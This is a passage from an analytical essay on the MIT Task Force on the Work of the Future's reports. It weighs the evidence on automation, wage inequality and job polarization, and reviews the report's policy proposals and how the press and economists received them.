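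The comparison shows that the American outcome was not inevitable, since one counterexample is enough for that, but it doesn't show which institutions made the difference. The four countries also differ in schools, immigration, family structure and much else, and Canada comes out ahead of Denmark although Danish incomes are more equal. *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014) by Raj Chetty and colleagues, which supplied the American figure, also found a range from 4.4 percent in Charlotte to 12.9 percent in San Jose. That range, among cities under the same federal labor law, is wider than the range among the four countries. The task force also acknowledged in an endnote that some other large market economies had adapted less successfully than the United States, but it left them out of the comparison.

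Canada is a weaker example than it looks. Greenspon and colleagues found that real median compensation grew about as much there as in the United States. Productivity grew much more slowly in Canada, particularly after 1976, but inequality also rose much less, and the two differences roughly canceled out. The Canadian data on hours are shaky, so these findings call for some caution.

### The case against blaming automation

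Mishel and Bivens accept that pay became much more unequal but deny that automation explains it. Their basic argument is that machines have replaced workers for two centuries, including in the 1950s and 1960s, when wages grew quickly at every level. Automation could explain the later rise in inequality only if it had sped up or become more harmful.

In MIT's 2019 interim report on the work of the future, Elisabeth Reynolds and her colleagues looked for a speed-up in several kinds of data and found a slowdown. Productivity grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995, and 1.3 percent from 2007 to 2016. About 13 percent of employment moved from shrinking to growing occupations in the 1970s, 9 percent in the 1980s and 6 percent in the 2000s.

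The data on occupations are serious evidence against the view that technology has been displacing workers at an unusual rate. The productivity data are weaker evidence, because so-so technology would displace people without raising productivity much. The institute's own table doesn't fully support its claim that indicators of automation fell between 1973 and 1995. Investment in computer hardware grew by 12.9 percent a year in that period, up from 10.6 percent before, and software investment grew by 16.4 percent, the fastest rate in the table. Computers therefore remain a plausible cause of the labor-market changes of the 1980s.

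The education explanation for rising inequality is much less plausible after 2000. If technology mainly helps graduates, the college wage gap should grow when inequality does. Bivens and Mishel's later paper found that the gap between the 95th percentile of wages and the median grew by 0.76 log points (roughly, percentage points) a year from 1979 to 2000 and by 1.00 from 2000 to 2019, while annual growth in the college gap fell from 1.00 to 0.13. Roughly 60 percent of the rise in wage inequality occurred among people with the same level of education, and the explanation doesn't address the enormous gains of the top 1 percent.

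Acemoglu and Restrepo give the best reply in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and measured how much each group had depended on routine work in industries that automated quickly. The groups that had depended on it most fell behind, which accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in relative wages between groups from 1980 to 2016. This is far more direct evidence than a comparison of national trends. But the study covers differences between groups, not within them, so automation can be the main reason machinists fell behind accountants without being the main reason for inequality as a whole. The effects of job-creating technologies are among the questions left to future research, according to MIT News (2022).

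Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much power employers have to set wages. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute argued in 2024 that if employers have a lot of this power, laws, unions and norms can do a great deal to change inequality, but if competition leaves employers little choice, technology becomes the major force. The task force blamed both technology and institutions, which seems right, but it never said how much each contributed.

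### Did employment really polarize?

Another objection concerns the evidence that jobs are polarizing. Studies of polarization usually rank occupations by average pay and track how many people work in each. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, instead sorted individual workers by real hourly wage, using the same cutoffs from 1973 onward. The share of workers with middle wages fell, but the share with high wages rose strongly and the share with low wages fell slightly, so on balance workers moved from middle to high wages.

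When Hunt and Nunn also checked the usual method, they found that the share of employment in low-wage occupations trended up only from 2002 to 2012, well after computers had spread through offices and factories. They found that the apparent growth before 2002 came from changes in how occupations were classified. In a short account for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they added that a person's wage is only weakly linked to the average wage in their occupation.

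With fixed cutoffs, people move into the top group when everyone's real pay rises, even if the kinds of jobs haven't changed. The method also combines workers whose pay changed in different ways, so women's rising wages can hide the losses of men without degrees. Even so, because the task force measured job quality by pay, sorting workers by individual pay suits the question better than sorting them by occupation. The task force's figure of a fall from 38 to 23 percent still holds, since it concerns only middle-skill occupations. Its claim that digital technology also drove growth in low-wage work is now doubtful.

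### After 2019

Pay at the bottom then rose unexpectedly fast. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that the tight labor market after the pandemic reversed about a third of the increase in the gap between high and low wages since 1980. They also found that real pay for low-wage workers rose more in states where workers were scarcer. Young people without a college education increasingly left badly paid jobs for better ones, which forced employers to compete.

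This is important evidence about employers' power, and it comes partly from the task force's own co-chair. Neither workers' skills nor the available technology had changed much in two or three years, yet pay at the low end rose once workers could find other jobs. The rise also supports the hope that scarce labor would improve jobs, but the effect lasts only while the labor market stays tight. By 2025, pay was growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker, and hiring has stayed weak since.

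In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Summers used more than a century of data on occupations and found that 1990 to 2017 was the calmest period for the labor market since 1880, much as Mishel and Bivens had argued. More recently, low-paid and middle-paid occupations have both lost share to high-paid ones. Growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled, and retail sales employment fell by 25 percent in a decade, probably because of online shopping. The share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has risen by more than half since 2010.

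Employment polarization in the task force's sense had therefore stopped by the early 2020s. This is good news about the average job, but much less good for people without degrees, who can't easily take the new jobs. The task force's worry about access to good careers has proved more accurate than its description of which kinds of jobs were growing.

Output grew fast in the third quarter of 2026 while employers hardly hired, so output per worker must have risen quickly. That fits the theory of late gains better than the theory of so-so technology, although one quarter during an AI investment boom is weak evidence. Meanwhile, average hourly pay has fallen behind prices. A burst of inflation can cause this for a while, because employers adjust wages less often than shops adjust prices. But from 1973 to 2000 average pay largely kept up with productivity while median pay fell behind, and over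 the past year average pay has fallen behind productivity too.

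## What the report proposed and how it was received

The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future blamed technology and institutions for stagnant pay, and its remedies addressed both. It wrote most about education and training, then listed four other areas: taxes, the role of workers in companies, innovation that complements workers, and public investment in technology. It called these "early thoughts" and left the details to its final report.

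### Training

The task force expected automation to hurt people without four-year degrees most, so it focused on the institutions that teach them. The largest group is the country's roughly 1,200 community colleges, which offer low-cost two-year degrees and shorter courses to about 12 million students. Fewer than 40 percent of those who enroll earn a certificate or degree from any institution within six years.

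Good evidence suggests that colleges can improve on this. Researchers randomly assigned students at the City University of New York to a program that combined money, tutoring and advising with enrollment requirements. After three years, 40 percent had graduated, compared with 22 percent of the control group. The gap shrank to 10 percentage points after six years, so part of the effect was that students finished sooner. Three Ohio colleges copied the program, and 19 percent of participants earned a degree or credential within two years, compared with 8 percent of the others. A degree helps the task force's case only if it raises pay. *From Degrees to Dollars* (2023), by the research organization MDRC, found that the Ohio program raised earnings by 11 percent in the sixth year.

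The task force thought the evidence was perhaps even more promising for sectoral training programs, which prepare people for jobs in a particular industry. These programs screen applicants for basic literacy, math and punctuality, then provide soft-skills training and three to eight months of occupational training, often with an employer or community college. Afterward they help participants find a job and stay in touch with them. In eight of eleven recent evaluations, participants' earnings rose by around 20 percent or more in the short to medium run. That would make up for most or all of the earnings men without degrees had lost since 1980.

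The evaluations cover only people who passed the screening, so the result may not apply to others. A trained worker may also take a job that someone else would have gotten. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that the gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, not just from getting more of them into work. The task force wanted workers to make such moves, but they can do so only while those industries have openings.

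The task force likewise called the hope that "if we skill them, jobs will come" an inadequate basis for policy, because training changes what workers can do but not employers' incentives. It also admitted that researchers know surprisingly little about how adults learn. Published studies suggested that letting learners set their own pace was as likely to harm learning as to help it.

### Taxes

The task force argued that the tax code gives firms a reason to replace people with machines. Firms can write off equipment quickly, and income from capital is taxed at low rates, while wages are subject to both income and payroll taxes. If a worker earns $50,000 a year, the employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax raises the cost to $53,825. A machine that does the same work for $52,000 is then cheaper, though without the tax the firm would have kept the worker. Taxes can therefore encourage so-so technologies.

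The task force listed the research and development tax credit among the subsidies for capital, but that credit goes largely toward researchers' wages and does not cover buying equipment. Firms can also deduct wages and most training costs immediately. Capital's tax advantage over labor therefore comes mainly from taxes on wages and generous write-offs for machines.

The task force wanted to bring the two closer together and to give firms a tax break for training, which Reynolds described as a possible tax credit in WBUR's *Robots Won't Take Away All Our Jobs, MIT Report Finds* (2019). Only programs that led to recognized credentials would qualify, so that workers could take their skills elsewhere. This restriction makes sense, since firms are reluctant to pay for skills that a competitor can hire away. But the credit would also reward firms for training they would have provided anyway, and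 the task force did not estimate its cost or effect.

Congress has since gone against the report's approach to machinery with a July 2025 tax act that permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year. But the act also extended Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, to job training courses as short as eight weeks.

### A voice for workers

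The argument for giving workers a say is that companies' decisions can impose losses on other people. A company that closes a plant saves the wages, but its former workers can lose income for years, and the town suffers too. Managers who care only about shareholders have no reason to count these losses, so they will close some plants that are worth keeping open. The task force concluded that "simple economic efficiency" requires companies to give workers some weight.

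In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, revised its statement on the purpose of companies to include workers and communities. The Economist responded in an editorial, *What Companies Are For*, that chief executives have no mandate to decide what society needs and that competition would do more good. In endnote 112 the task force called the editorial a "reasoned defense" of shareholder capitalism, but objected that The Economist had ignored the costs to workers.

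The objection is fair, because competition does not make a company pay for the damage its layoffs cause. Still, there are other ways to make it pay. American states already charge higher unemployment insurance taxes to companies that lay off many workers, and they could charge much more. Workers' representatives also have little reason to defend the unemployed or the rest of the town.

The task force saw the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 as an obstacle. Employers had been setting up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out, so Congress banned such unions. The ban also makes it hard for American workplaces without a union to set up works councils, the elected bodies through which German employees deal with management. Volkswagen wanted a works council at its Tennessee factory and believed it would need a union first. The task force wrote as though the ban also kept workers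 off company boards, which is doubtful because the ban covers labor organizations, not boards of directors.

The task force thought that simply repealing the ban would not solve the problem. It suggested letting employees organize by region and industry, but was "uncertain precisely what rules should govern worker representation". It also conceded that American unions had arguably been too strong for part of the postwar period.

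Later research suggests that board seats have less effect than either side assumed. For *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after August 1994. Only the older ones had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Worker directors did not reduce investment, and if anything raised it, but they had no clear effect on wages. That should reassure investors, but it is disappointing for anyone who hopes board seats will reconnect pay with productivity.

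### Innovation and public research

As one way to encourage technology that complements workers, the task force suggested that the government teach good management to small firms, much as agricultural extension services teach farming methods, because new tools tend to bring benefits only after firms reorganize. In one study it cited, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to Indian textile plants and found that productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. This shows only that management raises productivity, and a better-run mill may need fewer people.

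MIT Technology Review described a project closer to what the task force had in mind. Julie Shah, a roboticist on the task force, helped build an AI system for the maternity ward of a Boston hospital, where a nurse manager assigns patients to rooms and nurses as conditions change. The system learned by observing doctors and nurses make these decisions in a simulated ward. Medical staff agreed with 90 percent of its suggestions, and accepting the easy ones left nurses more time for difficult cases.

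The project was only a proof of concept, and it could raise or lower pay. Nurses need about ten years of practice to schedule a ward well. If software supplies that skill, a hospital could give the job to less experienced nurses and pay them less. The task force had no test that a funding agency could use to predict the outcome.

It also wanted the government to spend more on research in AI and robotics. Knowing that many people feared these technologies, it gave two reasons: rich countries depend on leading in new industries, and a leader can "nudge innovation" toward helping workers. Without the second reason, it wrote, it would not have taken a position on the race for technological leadership. It noted that China's research spending had reached 88 percent of the American level in 2016, up from 34 percent in 2012. (The earlier figure looks too low. The OECD's data, which adjust for price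 differences, put China at roughly two-thirds in 2012.)

The historical examples support the first reason better than the second. Federal money helped produce nuclear power, the moon landing and modern computing, so governments can speed technology up. But the task force held computers largely responsible for the decline of middle-skill jobs. Nobody had steered computing toward helping ordinary workers, and the task force did not explain how an agency would steer future technologies that way.

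### Press coverage of the interim report

Much of the coverage came more or less directly from MIT. The World Economic Forum reprinted the university's news release, by Dizikes, under a new headline, *A new MIT report examines how to make technology to work*. Engineers Ireland ran a nearly identical text. Marrison's separate summary for SSTI, an American organization that promotes technology-based economic development, opens with a close paraphrase of the release.

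MIT's news office listed nine press mentions below Dizikes's original release. Mindell wrote one of the articles, for Forbes, and Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a visiting lecturer at MIT, wrote another for The Wall Street Journal. The other seven came from Forbes, The Boston Globe, Bloomberg, Axios and WBUR, Boston's public radio station. Reynolds told Axios that the current course would bring "greater income inequality, less social mobility, greater political unrest and greater income insecurity".

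The shorter accounts tended to emphasize training, the least controversial proposal. The Tech covered training and taxes but left out worker representation and shareholder capitalism. Autor told The Tech that fear of automation was itself causing labor shortages because people avoided careers they expected to disappear. On his blog, Wladawsky-Berger put skills "foremost" and listed the other four areas without discussing them. He also quoted a sentence from the news release as if it came from the report.

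WBUR's coverage was shorter but included more of the report's argument, including the part on worker representation. Reynolds told the station that trade, tax policy and weaker collective bargaining had also increased inequality. But WBUR repeated the report's misleading figure of 12 percent for growth in workers' compensation.

MIT Technology Review gave the most attention to power within companies. It blamed the pursuit of shareholder value and the decline of unions, and Autor told the magazine that America's "cowboy capitalism" was "showing its limitations". He contrasted it with Sweden, which has more robots per person but also strong unions, and where most people trust that they will share in the gains. The article was not an outside assessment, since MIT owns the magazine and everyone it interviewed worked or studied at MIT.

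The Tech, WBUR, the magazine and Wladawsky-Berger quoted no critics. One of the few objections came from a reader of Wladawsky-Berger's blog, who asked "Where are the metrics?" and thought rich countries needed additional jobs more than workers on boards. The complaint about metrics is justified, because the task force set no target for wages or training by which anyone could later judge its proposals.

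### Economists' responses

Economists outside MIT seem to have published almost nothing about the interim report. The Economic Policy Institute's dispute with Autor over automation and wages began years earlier, so it was not a reaction to the report. Acemoglu discussed the report's themes with MIT Technology Review and warned that tax incentives made schools "much more likely to use AI to get rid of teachers" than to help them. But the task force had taken the idea of so-so technology from him and thanked him for his advice, so his agreement adds little independent support.

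The sharpest criticism came a year later from ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology. Its target was a separate brief, *Taxes, Automation, and the Future of Work*, which Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo had written for the task force's project. They estimated the effective tax rate at more than 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. ITIF called the brief part of a "neo-Luddite reaction", rejected its comparison of tax rates, and argued that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

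A higher tax would mostly deter firms from buying machines that barely pay for themselves, because a very productive machine would still be worth buying. The economy loses little when firms give up those marginal machines, which supports the brief's position. But a large enough tax would also discourage the highly productive investments that ITIF wants to protect, and losing those would make everyone poorer.

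### The pandemic and the final report

Autor and Reynolds changed their emphasis when Covid-19 arrived. In July 2020 they published an essay, *The Nature of Work after the COVID Crisis: Too Few Low-Wage Jobs*, for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution. They expected people to keep working and meeting remotely, which would hurt the restaurants, hotels, cleaning firms and taxi services that depend on offices and business travel. They also expected large firms to gain ground, city centers to thin out, and employers to automate tasks during the crisis and keep the machines afterward.

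The interim report had warned of too many bad jobs, while the essay warned of too few. The two can be consistent, because the 2019 forecast covered twenty years and was based mainly on aging, while the essay described a shock to particular services. But the essay shows how much the forecast depended on steady demand for low-paid work. The essay was right that remote work, one of the causes it gave, would last. However, the shortage of low-wage jobs it predicted did not occur in 2021 and 2022, when low-wage workers were scarce instead.

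The task force published its final report on November 17, 2020. According to MIT News, it repeated its central claim that robots and AI "do not spell doom" for middle- and lower-wage workers because innovation also creates jobs. It had new evidence from Autor and colleagues, who estimated that about 63 percent of the jobs people did in 2018 had not existed in 1940.

In its final report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future sorted its recommendations into three areas: skills and training, job quality, and innovation. The biggest additions concerned job quality. The task force had not proposed a higher minimum wage in the interim report, but it now recommended a federal minimum of at least 40 percent of the national median wage, rising with inflation, along with broader unemployment insurance. The wage proposal was cautious, since in 2020 it would have raised the federal minimum from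 $7.25 an hour to roughly $8 to $10, depending on how the median is measured.

The final report also strengthened the argument for worker representation with survey research by Thomas Kochan, an MIT Sloan professor and task force member. He and his colleagues had found that nearly half of nonunion workers would vote for a union, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

Lohr (2020) covered the report for The New York Times in *Don't fear the robots, and other lessons from a study*. Axios wrote in *The robo-job apocalypse is being delayed* (2020) that the full effects of automation might take decades, giving politicians and business leaders a last chance to change labor and education policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Work*, the management scholars Miller and Davenport compared the task force's findings with their own 30 case studies of people working alongside AI. Such cases can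 show how jobs change, but they leave out people who lost their jobs to the software.

### What the authors did next

Reynolds went to the White House in 2021 as special assistant to the president for manufacturing and economic development, the title given in Porchlight Books' *David H Autor*. During her time there, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized semiconductor factories and authorized much larger research budgets, though later Congresses funded only part of the increase. With the act, Congress came closer to the task force's ideas on technological leadership than it did to those on worker representation. Reynolds returned to MIT later in 2022 and has since written mostly about industrial policy. *U.S. Industrial Transformation and the "How" of 21st Century Industrial Strategy* (2024) examines how a government can carry out an industrial strategy.

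Mindell has also moved toward manufacturing. His book *The New Lunar Society* (2025) is named after a group of inventors and industrialists in eighteenth-century England, and argues that the United States should again value the people who make and maintain things.

Autor has become more hopeful about AI, with conditions. In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, he argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people without elite degrees do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other experts. *Expertise* (2025), which he wrote with Neil Thompson, shows why this could also go badly for some workers. When technology takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people can do what remains, so pay rises and employment falls, as happened to accounting clerks. Automating the difficult parts lets more people do the job, which raises employment but lowers pay, as happened to inventory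 clerks.

Autor and Thompson's theory improves on the interim report, which predicted that technology would raise the pay of workers it complements. Under their theory, the scheduling system in the Boston maternity ward could let more nurses do the manager's job while lowering the pay of those who already do it.
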